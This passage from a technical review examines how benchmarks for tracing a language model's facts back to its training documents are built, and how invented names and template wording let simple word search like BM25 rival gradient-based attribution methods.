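| All 1,000 planted documents | A million ordinary web pages | 6.9 | Someone planted the document |

In the last case, a template that was useless for telling the planted documents apart becomes a strong clue, because the web pages don't use it. BM25 now ranks all the planted documents above the web pages, which cuts the serious candidates from a million to 1,000, but the template still doesn't show which of those is about Tavrik.

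A plain gradient product doesn't discount a common template in this way, although curvature corrections may.

### The template queries in FTRACE

Tests with real facts can contain templates too. The real half of FTRACE pairs natural Wikipedia sentences with template queries. Akyürek and colleagues count 31,479 of these queries for 41 relations, an average of nearly 770 per relation.

Some templates, such as "works for", are phrases a Wikipedia author might well use, but others are odd. One query states that Comptroller of Maryland is a legal term in Maryland. A sentence that counts as supporting it only reports that the Maryland Comptroller election of 2010 took place on 2 November. The words "legal term" don't help BM25 find this sentence and could lead it to sentences about the law, so the match depends on "Comptroller" and "Maryland".

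A template can therefore lower the overlap between a query and its source as well as raise it. Templates also make FTRACE's real facts only partly natural, so BM25's lead on them may not carry over to questions people ask in their own words.

### Paraphrasing the queries

In 2024, Chen and colleagues tested how much BM25 depends on the wording of these queries. They picked 100 queries at random and built a collection of 10,000 training examples, containing all the supporting examples for those queries and a random selection of others. They ran BM25 on the original queries, then had a small open model paraphrase each one and ran BM25 again.

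| Queries | Precision, top 1 | Recall, top 1 | Precision, top 10 | Recall, top 10 | Precision, top 25 | Recall, top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Paraphrased | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

Precision is the share of retrieved examples that state the fact. Recall is low for the top result because many facts have dozens of supporting examples.

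BM25 lost about a quarter of its precision when the queries were paraphrased, so shared wording evidently helps it even on real facts. It probably kept the rest because the paraphrased queries still contained the names. Some of the loss may also have come from the names, because BM25 split text only at spaces in this test, and a paraphrase that changed "Maryland" to "Maryland's" would have broken a match. The loss could be larger in a full search, where more sentences would mention the same people and BM25 would need the remaining words to tell those sentences apart.

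TracIn did much worse on the same collection, placing a supporting example first for 19 percent of the original queries. It tended to retrieve sentences with the same missing word as the query. For the query about the Comptroller of Maryland, it correctly ranked the sentence about the 2010 election first. Its second result was a sentence saying that something "is found in" a list of American states, with Maryland as the blank. That sentence has little in common with the query except the answer, but that is enough to make the error signals at the output similar.

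TracIn also missed examples that stated the right fact but had a different word blanked out. For a gradient method, which word the model has to predict can matter as much as how the sentence is worded. A planted fact would be easier to trace if the model always had to predict the same name in both its documents and its query.

Chen and colleagues also tried comparing internal representations, which ranked sentences of a similar kind highest. The top three results for the Maryland query were about the mayor of Moscow, an embassy in Nicosia and the town council of Edmonton. They point out that this method always gives similar texts similar scores, so results come in clusters, and if the top cluster is wrong, all the top results are wrong. This could make scores on planted facts erratic, because ten near-identical documents about one fact would tend to rank close together, and a method would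 find nearly all of them or nearly none.

### A generator that repeats names

The collection that includes the Zorgon-Calidus government shows how much a prompt can shape invented text. Chang, Park and colleagues gave GPT-4 a short passage based on Wikipedia and told it to write more than 20 sentences about invented entities, following the same pattern. Every sentence had to start and end with a named entity, and GPT-4 was to avoid pronouns as far as possible. This format suited their measurements, which recorded the probability the model assigned to the name at the end of a sentence.

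In the passage about the government of Mars, the name Zorgon appears 14 times in 20 sentences. A human writer would probably have replaced many of these with "he" or "the government". GPT-4 also paraphrased each passage using a simpler prompt with no rule about names. In one such paraphrase of this passage, Zorgon appears 6 times in 13 sentences.

BM25 scores don't rise in proportion to these counts, because each additional mention of a name adds less than the one before. In a document of average length, the name's weight is multiplied by 1 for one mention, 2.0 for 6 mentions and 2.26 for 14. Most of the gain comes from the first few mentions, which ordinary prose about a person usually contains.

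For a gradient method, the effect could be in either direction. Each mention gives the model another chance to learn the name during training. But a model can often predict a repeated name from earlier in the same document, and words it predicts confidently add little to the gradient.

For each of the 120 passages in this collection, five test sentences are copied word for word from the passage, five are paraphrases, and five are questions that require some inference, combining information from several sentences. The copied sentences would be trivial for BM25 to trace, since every word would match. The paraphrases keep the final name and often much of the other wording. One changes "underwent significant political reform under Zorgon's leadership" to "experienced substantial political transformation during Zorgon's leadership".

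For the last group, the researchers told GPT-4 to avoid the passage's wording as much as possible, then used a second prompt to have it check that each question was clear. Some wording still carried over. One test sentence describes a "diplomatic initiative to establish interplanetary ties" and ends with "Deimos", a real moon of Mars. The passage contains both "diplomatic initiative" and "establish interplanetary ties". This query has no invented name, but its phrasing would probably lead a text search straight to the source.

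### Questions written from the documents

Kirchenbauer and colleagues wanted their invented documents to look like ordinary web pages. Their prompts ruled out time travel, space travel and openings such as "In a world". They gave GPT-4o a year and some random words for each of 100 premises to make the events differ. GPT-4o wrote 15 documents about each event, all from that event's sheet of details.

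It then wrote five questions about each document, with the document in its prompt. The answer is usually a phrase from the text. Questions written this way can easily repeat the document's vocabulary, including terms that exist nowhere else. One asks about the first pilot test of the "Ring of Silence Protocol", and another, based on a different document about the same event, asks where people first used a "sound-absorbing moat". The answer to both is Lake Ypsilon. The phrase "sound-absorbing moat" would identify the event almost as well as a name. Some questions, such as "What did the diary become a symbol of?", contain much less that would help a search find the document.

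Using this collection to test tracing would require a new answer key. Each question has one source document, but the other 14 documents about the event draw on the same sheet and may state the same fact. If the key listed only the source document, a method would lose points for finding others that state the fact.

The researchers report that GPT-4o wrote many duplicate questions for the collection. Removing these and the questions it could answer blind reduced the total from 7,500 to 3,036. The researchers also checked whether documents about different events were too similar by comparing groups of such documents. Of all the distinct named entities in two groups, 2 to 7 percent appeared in both, compared with 18 to 39 percent of distinct words.

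These figures have no human baseline, and they depend on the size of the groups. But they suggest that the events share much general vocabulary and few names. BM25 would give little weight to the shared vocabulary and use the names to tell the events apart. The overlap that complicates a study of memorization would therefore help BM25 little in a tracing test.

### Human sentences with invented names

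A third approach keeps the sentences that people wrote and replaces only the details. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models reason less well about unfamiliar content. It takes the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and creates ten invented versions of each by replacing the people, places, organisations, numbers and dates.

Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the new names, which had to be "pronounceable but unattested". Its instructions prohibited ordinary first names, surnames and city names, and gave "Lucien" and "Margaux" as examples of bad output. They also prohibited endings such as "-ton" and "-ford" if these made a name look like a real place or family. The researchers checked that none of the names appeared on Wikipedia or in a web search.

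This method removes the machine's phrasing but makes the names as exclusive as possible. If researchers trained a model on all ten versions of an introduction, the versions would differ only in their names, numbers and dates. BM25 would probably find the right one easily. Ordinary names would make the text more natural, but some would belong to real people the model had already read about. The researchers banned those names to rule out such earlier knowledge.

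None of these three collections was designed to test fact tracing. The first two are for studying learning and memorization, and the models in *MemoReason* read the documents in their prompts instead of training on them. There seem to be no published tracing scores for any of the three, so their likely effects on tracing are inferred from how the text was made.

### Comparing machine-written and human text

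Text from language models can share more words with a search query than human text does. *Generating Synthetic Documents for Cross-Encoder Re-Rankers* (Askari, Kanoulas and colleagues, 2023) compared answers from ChatGPT with human answers to the same 24,322 questions. On average, ChatGPT's answers contained 34.6 percent of the words in the question, and the human answers contained 25.5 percent.

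BM25 was also much better at finding ChatGPT's answers than human ones. Its mean average precision, which is high when the right answers rank near the top, was 0.370 for ChatGPT's answers and 0.143 for the human ones. The researchers suspect that ChatGPT often repeated the question, and that its longer answers had more chances to match. The human collection also had more than twice as many answers, which probably made the search harder.

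ChatGPT was given the question when it wrote each answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, removed that advantage. They had Llama 3 rewrite eight collections of human-written documents without changing the meaning, and had GPT-4 separately reword the queries. They then measured whether BM25 ranked the human or the rewritten versions higher, on a scale from −1 (always the rewritten version) to 1 (always the human version).

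With human-written queries, BM25 favoured the human-written documents in all eight collections, with scores from 0.04 to 0.37. With GPT-4's queries, the scores fell in every collection and ranged from −0.04 to 0.19. BM25 favours documents whose vocabulary resembles the query's, not machine-written documents in general. The researchers could predict its preference from how well the word frequencies matched (a correlation of 0.95).

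Many tests with planted facts use a language model to write both the documents and the queries, so their vocabularies should match better than if people had written the queries. This should matter little in a collection of only such documents, because the right and wrong documents are worded in similar ways. It could matter more when researchers mix the planted documents into human text, because the planted documents would then have a small advantage over everything else, in addition to any advantage from their names.

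Huang and colleagues also found that the rewritten documents repeated individual words less than the originals and used more synonyms. Machine-written text therefore doesn't always repeat words in a way that helps BM25. If a document alternates between "small" and "tiny", an exact match on either word is less likely.

Language models also don't seem to overuse names unless someone tells them to. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) compares human and machine-written text in nine languages and reports that the human text had more specific names, places and dates. An earlier study of older models, *Real or Fake Text?* (2022), counted names that had not appeared earlier in the same text. Generated news and speeches had fewer of them per sentence than human ones, but generated stories had more. Neither result shows how often a document repeats the name of its main subject, which is what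 the prompt for the Zorgon-Calidus passage changed. But both suggest that the passage's density of names came from the prompt and is not typical of machine-written text.

Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, labelled each word by its part of speech and looked for recurring sequences. These sequences appeared more often in model outputs than in human reference texts. For example, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share the sequence article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun.

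BM25 can't detect this kind of similarity because it compares only words. Methods that use the model might, and this is more plausible given Kim and colleagues' finding that gradients respond strongly to the format of an answer. If they do, a gradient method could rate planted documents from a single generator as more alike than documents by many human authors, making the right one harder to pick out. An experiment could test this by having people and a language model write documents about the same invented facts, with the same names and similar lengths.

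## Can a test keep invented facts and remove the shortcut?

Test builders have made names less useful as clues, but each redesign so far leaves another clue that a method could use. The two most ambitious attempts are the altered facts of Jiao and colleagues and the invented encyclopedia of Li and colleagues. Removing the top-ranked documents and retraining the model is another way to check the retrieval scores.

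### Real names with wrong answers

Jiao and colleagues started with short real facts, each with a prompt and an answer. They chose 20 answers, such as Italy, and gave each a false replacement, such as Canada. They made this replacement in half of the training examples whose correct answer was Italy. One altered example places the origin of caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, in Canada. With 3,000 unrelated facts added, the training set has 5,473 examples.

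The researchers set aside a tenth of the facts that had these 20 answers to use as test questions. They used a question as a query only if the fine-tuned model gave the expected false answer in all five attempts. For example, a model completed "Pietro Ferrero's life ended in" with "Canada" instead of "Italy".

A model would seldom make these mistakes without training on the altered examples. Llama 3.1 8B gave the false replacement for 2 percent of the held-back questions without that training and for 44 percent after it. The two smaller models, Pythia-1B and Llama 3.2 1B, gave it for only 9 and 14 percent.

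| Method | Pythia-1B: Recall@50 | Pythia-1B: MRR | Llama 3.2 1B: Recall@50 | Llama 3.2 1B: MRR | Llama 3.1 8B: Recall@50 | Llama 3.1 8B: MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| Internal representations | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.30 |

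Gradient similarity now beats BM25, which led on FTRACE, and Jiao and colleagues conclude that altering the answers broke the lexical overlap. But BM25 still usually ranks a supporting example first or close to it, with an MRR between 0.68 and 0.83, and fails mainly at finding the other supporting examples.

### The answer becomes the clue

The examples suggest why. *Counterfact*, the published dataset for this test, records each altered example's true answer and its replacement, and describes the altered examples as the ones to retrieve. The example about the cheese therefore seems to count as support for the query about Ferrero, although the two have different subjects and relations and share only the replacement of Italy with Canada.

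None of these examples states where Ferrero died. The test measures whether a method can find the examples that taught the model to replace Italy with Canada. This is a reasonable test of influence, but it isn't the usual fact-tracing task. A method could also do well just by looking for the answer "Canada". Gradient methods can do this easily because they respond to a shared answer.

BM25 is likely to do poorly here, even if its query includes the answer. If 124 of the 5,473 examples contain "Canada", and "life" and "ended" each occur in 100, then "Canada" has a rarity weight of 3.8 and the other two words have a combined weight of 8.0. BM25 would therefore rank an example about someone whose life ended in Moscow above the one about the cheese. It would still rank first an example that contains all three words, which would explain a high MRR with low recall.

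Matching the answer isn't always enough. If the replacements all go in the same direction as in the published examples, Canada replaces both Italy and Australia, and Rome replaces both Moscow and Vienna. "Quarterback" and "goaltender" replace each other, so each is the right answer in some examples and the wrong one in others. Scoring these cases separately would show whether a method can tell one replacement from another.

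An even simpler check would give every example with the query's answer the same score, as the FTRACE experiments did. If this rule reached a recall of about 0.6, gradient similarity's lead would be weak evidence that the method traces anything beyond the answer.

### An invented encyclopedia with disguised questions

Li and colleagues keep the invented names and vary the text around them. Their collection, FakeWiki, has several versions of each article. Paraphrases count as valid sources, but anti-documents, which keep the name but not the answers, do not.

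A third kind of document contains the answers but is about an unrelated topic. A language model received the questions and answers about one article and hid each answer in an inconspicuous place, such as a footnote or caption, in an article about something else. The model was told to use wording that a keyword search would miss and not to mention the questions.

These hidden-answer documents also count as valid sources, which is hard to justify. An article about bridges with a veiled reference to Lisbon in a footnote doesn't state where Tavrik was born, so an auditor couldn't use it to verify the answer.

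Each article has five questions of at most 20 words, with answers of at most five. The researchers asked each question plainly and in four disguises:

- Role-play presents the question as, say, a historian's memo.
- Added noise puts irrelevant sentences before the question.
- Obfuscation replaces at least half of the main words with unrelated ones and records the substitutions.
- Indirect questions hide the original in something like a riddle or an allegory.

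A tracing method receives the model's response and, in some versions, the question. The table shows Recall@10, the percentage of cases in which at least one valid source ranks in the top ten, averaged over nine models.

| Question | Best baseline | SteerFuse | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Obfuscation | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Added noise | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
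| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |

"Best baseline" is the best of eleven search methods, chosen separately for each model and type of question. SteerFuse combines a text search with the model's internal representations. The trained ranker is a small neural network that learned to match responses to their documents, using responses about 80 percent of the articles. The researchers tested it on the other articles.

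Scores in all three columns fall sharply on indirect questions, and the ranker's lead over the best baseline shrinks from 21.5 points to 5.7. The missing clues are one likely reason. Another is that the model may not have answered the question. Li and colleagues don't report discarding wrong answers, and an indirect question about a birthplace could easily prompt a reply that names no place. No document would then be the right source, so a low score would not measure how well the tracing method works.

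Obfuscating a question can also move a clue into the model's response instead of removing it. For Qwen2.5-7B, a search method that used both the question and the response scored 70.9 on plain questions but 18.3 on obfuscated ones. When the method used only the response, its score rose from 7.3 to 59.2. The model probably decoded the question and repeated it in its response, where the search could find the name.

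### Why MinHash is a poor substitute for BM25

Nine of the eleven baselines compare learned representations of texts, and the other two are versions of MinHash, which estimates word overlap. None is BM25 or a gradient method. In a shorter summary, Li and colleagues mention seven baselines, the best of which averages 35.0 across all types of question, while the best of the eleven averages 37.3. The ranker averages 52.2 in both comparisons, so its margin depends somewhat on which baselines are included. A strong word-matching method could reduce it further.

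MinHash found a valid source for no more than 0.5 percent of queries with any model or type of question. This doesn't show that word matching fails on FakeWiki, because MinHash is unsuited to comparing a short answer with a long document. It estimates

shared items / all distinct items in either text

where the items are short runs of words. To keep the example simple, take single words instead. Suppose that a question and its answer contain 12 distinct words, and the right article contains all of them among its 300 distinct words. The overlap is 12/300, or 0.04. An unrelated article with 100 distinct words might share only five common ones, such as "the" and "was". Its overlap is 5/107, or 0.047, so it ranks higher.

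BM25 would avoid this mistake by giving the rare name far more weight than the common words. MinHash weights all words equally and heavily penalizes long articles. If the query is only a three-word answer, even if the 300-word article contains all three words, the overlap is 0.01. MinHash estimates the overlap from a limited number of random samples, so sampling error can easily hide a difference that small. It works much better on texts of similar length, and Li and colleagues also used it to remove near-duplicate articles.

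BM25 might do very well on the plain questions. Suppose a question names its subject, and the name occurs only in the article, one paraphrase and one anti-document. A search for the name would put all three in the top ten, and the query would count as a success even though the anti-document took up one of the ten places.

Recall@1 is a stricter test because an anti-document in first place counts as a failure. For Qwen3-8B on plain questions, BGE, one of the baselines, ranked a valid source first for 12.5 percent of queries but had one in the top five for 39.8 percent. We would expect such a gap if BGE often found documents on the right subject but ranked an anti-document above the valid sources. The researchers don't report how often this happened.

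### Clues in the edited documents

The trained ranker may be using a cue that the baselines lack. Its training data included anti-documents labelled as wrong, and a language model wrote the test's anti-documents from the same instructions. The instructions were to change or delete as little of an article as possible so that none of the five questions could be answered. The resulting articles may be vaguer than the originals or have gaps, and a ranker could learn to rank such articles lower without checking whether they support the response.

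Researchers could test whether the editing left a recognisable trace by training a ranker that receives the documents without the response. If the ranker could distinguish anti-documents from originals, the editing would have left such a trace.

A ranker can also score high on plain questions without using anything the target model learned. The ranker works from the target model's internal representations, a separate text-comparison model, or both. On plain questions, the text-only version did best, scoring in the high seventies. On obfuscated questions, the target model's representations scored more than three times as high as the text-only version, which is better evidence that the model's internal state carries information about the source.

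Anti-documents may also make the answer key wrong. The researchers describe the nine models as trained on the anti-documents along with the other versions. If an article says Tavrik was born in Lisbon and its anti-document changes this to Porto, a model may learn to answer "Porto". The anti-document would then be the real source of the answer, but the key would count it as an error. Leaving the anti-documents out of training and adding them only for the search would prevent this. It would also make the task harder for gradient methods, which would have to score documents the model had never trained on.

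### Retraining as a check

Researchers often use retrieval tests in place of retraining. The *Evaluation* page in the documentation for Bergson, a library of tracing software from the research group EleutherAI, offers a retrieval test on synthetic facts for models too large to retrain many times. Such a test is a good substitute only if the documents it counts as correct are the ones whose removal affects the retrained model.

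Jiao and colleagues used real facts from FTRACE to compare BM25 with LESS, a gradient method designed for choosing fine-tuning data. They removed the ten examples each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how often it still answered correctly.

| Model | BM25: Recall@50 | LESS: Recall@50 | Accuracy without BM25's choices | Accuracy without LESS's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
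| Pythia-1B | 0.78 | 0.17 | 49% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.86 | 0.17 | 36% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 0.04 | 39% | 29% |

LESS found few of the supporting examples, yet all three models were less accurate when retrained without the examples it chose than without those the other method chose. The researchers don't give the accuracy of a model retrained with nothing removed, so the table doesn't show how much removing either method's choices lowered accuracy.

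The missing comparison matters because retraining alone changes some answers. Yu and colleagues retrained a small version of mT5 eight times on the complete FTRACE data, with different random seeds. On 50 facts that the original model had answered correctly, the retrained models averaged 86 percent correct, ranging from 80 to 92. A six-point gap, like the one for Llama 3.2 1B, could therefore be due to chance.

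They then removed the same number of examples for each method, up to 11,522 of the 1.56 million, and compared the results with those of models retrained with no examples removed. The table shows the results for the largest removal. "Log-odds" marks the versions that use the negative log-odds loss.

| Examples removed | Share of supporting examples removed | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts (points) | Fall on other facts with the same relations (points) |
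|---|---|---|---|
| All supporting examples | 100% | 9 | 1.1 |
| BM25's choices | 76% | 15 | 2.4 |
| TRAK's choices | 13% | 8 | 4.2 |
| TRAK's choices, log-odds | 24% | 40 | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC's choices | 17% | 30 | 10.9 |
| EK-FAC's choices, log-odds | 27% | 44 | 15.3 |
| Grad-Dot's choices | 8% | 7 | 3.1 |
| Grad-Dot's choices, log-odds | 17% | 22 | 8.4 |

Removing the examples selected by BM25 lowered accuracy by 3 points for 2,000 examples, 5 for 5,000 and 15 for 11,522. The 15-point drop comes from three retrained models and has a standard error of 5 points. Removing the examples selected by standard EK-FAC lowered accuracy much more at every size, but at the largest size, standard TRAK and Grad-Dot lowered it no more than BM25. Gradient methods therefore find more influential examples than a text search only in some cases, depending on the method and, in these tests, on the loss function.

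*TRAK* used a less careful comparison in the experiment that favoured its gradient method over BM25. It measured the fall in accuracy from 100 percent instead of from the accuracy of a retrained model, so it counted ordinary changes between training runs as damage. It also removed the top 500 examples for each fact. These lists overlap more for some methods than for others, so the total removed ranged from 4,800 to 18,200 examples, depending on the method, when Yu and colleagues applied this rule.

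The last column of the table shows that retraining doesn't measure support for a particular fact either. Removing the examples chosen by the log-odds version of EK-FAC also lowered accuracy by 15 points on thousands of other facts with the same relations, such as other people's employers. Some of the removed examples must have taught the model what kind of answer a relation takes.

### Retraining on altered facts

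Jiao and colleagues ran a similar experiment on their altered facts, removing the top ten examples for each of the 20 answers. This table shows the share of queries for which the retrained model still gave the false answer. A lower figure means the removed examples mattered more.

| Examples removed | Pythia-1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25's choices | 18% | 22% | 27% |
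| Internal representations' choices | 13% | 28% | 20% |
| Gradient similarity's choices | 13% | 10% | 1% |
| LESS's choices | 12% | 15% | 23% |
| Grad-Dot's choices | 17% | 24% | 33% |

The researchers present this as agreement between retrieval and retraining. Gradient similarity does well on both, but the two tests agree less closely for other methods. On Llama 3.1 8B, internal representations had almost the same recall and MRR as gradient similarity. Yet when the model was retrained without the examples they picked, it still gave the false answer for 20 percent of queries, compared with only 1 percent when it was retrained without those picked by gradient similarity. The two methods must have picked different supporting examples, and retrieval scores treat all supporting examples as equally good.

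Only the results for Llama 3.1 8B are based on many queries. BM25 and gradient similarity differ there by about 30 of 115 queries. For the smaller models, which had 66 and 36 queries, they differ by three or four.

This experiment also lacks a model retrained on the complete data. Before the removal, every query produced the false answer in all five attempts. After retraining without the examples BM25 selected, the rate fell to 27 percent or less, although these were only ten examples per answer, out of an average of about 60 altered ones. Much of the fall may therefore have come from retraining itself.

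### What each remedy leaves

The table compares these redesigns with the two from earlier tests, FTRACE-Synth's alternative spellings and the distractors in the function task.

| Remedy | Clue it removes or weakens | Clue it leaves | Methods tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several surface forms per name | Identical spelling | Documents that happen to use the query's spelling; an exclusive name for methods that can link the spellings | BM25, TracIn, internal representations |
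| Distractors that copy the query | The query's sentence pattern | The function's name; an answer that supporting documents repeat | BM25, gradient methods, internal representations |
| Altered answers | A subject shared by the query and its support | The shared false answer | BM25, gradient methods, internal representations |
| Anti-documents | The subject's name and topic as proof of support | Possible traces of editing; the name itself when any valid source in the top ten counts | Text-comparison models, MinHash, SteerFuse, trained ranker |
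| Hidden-answer documents | The name and topic | The disguised answer; possibly a recognisable style | As for anti-documents |
| Disguised questions | The question's wording | Whatever the response repeats | As for anti-documents |

No remedy in the table has a complete set of results. FakeWiki has the most varied clues but no scores for BM25 or gradient methods. In the tests that include both, a name or an answer can identify most of the supporting documents.

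### Making the name less exclusive

A test can't remove all overlap, but it can include other documents with the same overlap. Some documents about the rest of Tavrik's life would mention Lisbon for another reason, for example "Tavrik opened a shop in Lisbon".

With the rarity weights from the earlier example, BM25 gives this sentence a score of 17.4 and "Tavrik was born in Lisbon" a score of 18.3. If the real source instead calls Tavrik "a native of Lisbon", it matches the same query words as this sentence, and BM25 can separate the two only by repetition and length. Other invented people should also come from Lisbon, so that the answer alone doesn't identify the source.

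This makes the answer key less certain. A model trained on the document about the shop might answer that Tavrik was born in Lisbon, so a gradient method that ranked that document highly could be correct about its influence and still lose points. The more closely a wrong document resembles the right one, the more likely it is to have affected the answer.

Retraining can settle this more easily for planted facts than for real ones because the collections are small. Researchers could train one model on everything and another on everything except the documents that state the birthplace. If the second model doesn't answer "Lisbon", the documents about the shop weren't enough for it to learn the answer, although they might still have contributed. All the removal experiments described above use real names, and there seem to be none on wholly invented facts.

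Such a test would also need three crude baselines: one that ranks documents by the name alone, one that ranks them by the answer alone, and one that ranks them without using the query. If any of these scored about as well as the methods being tested, the documents would still contain a shortcut.
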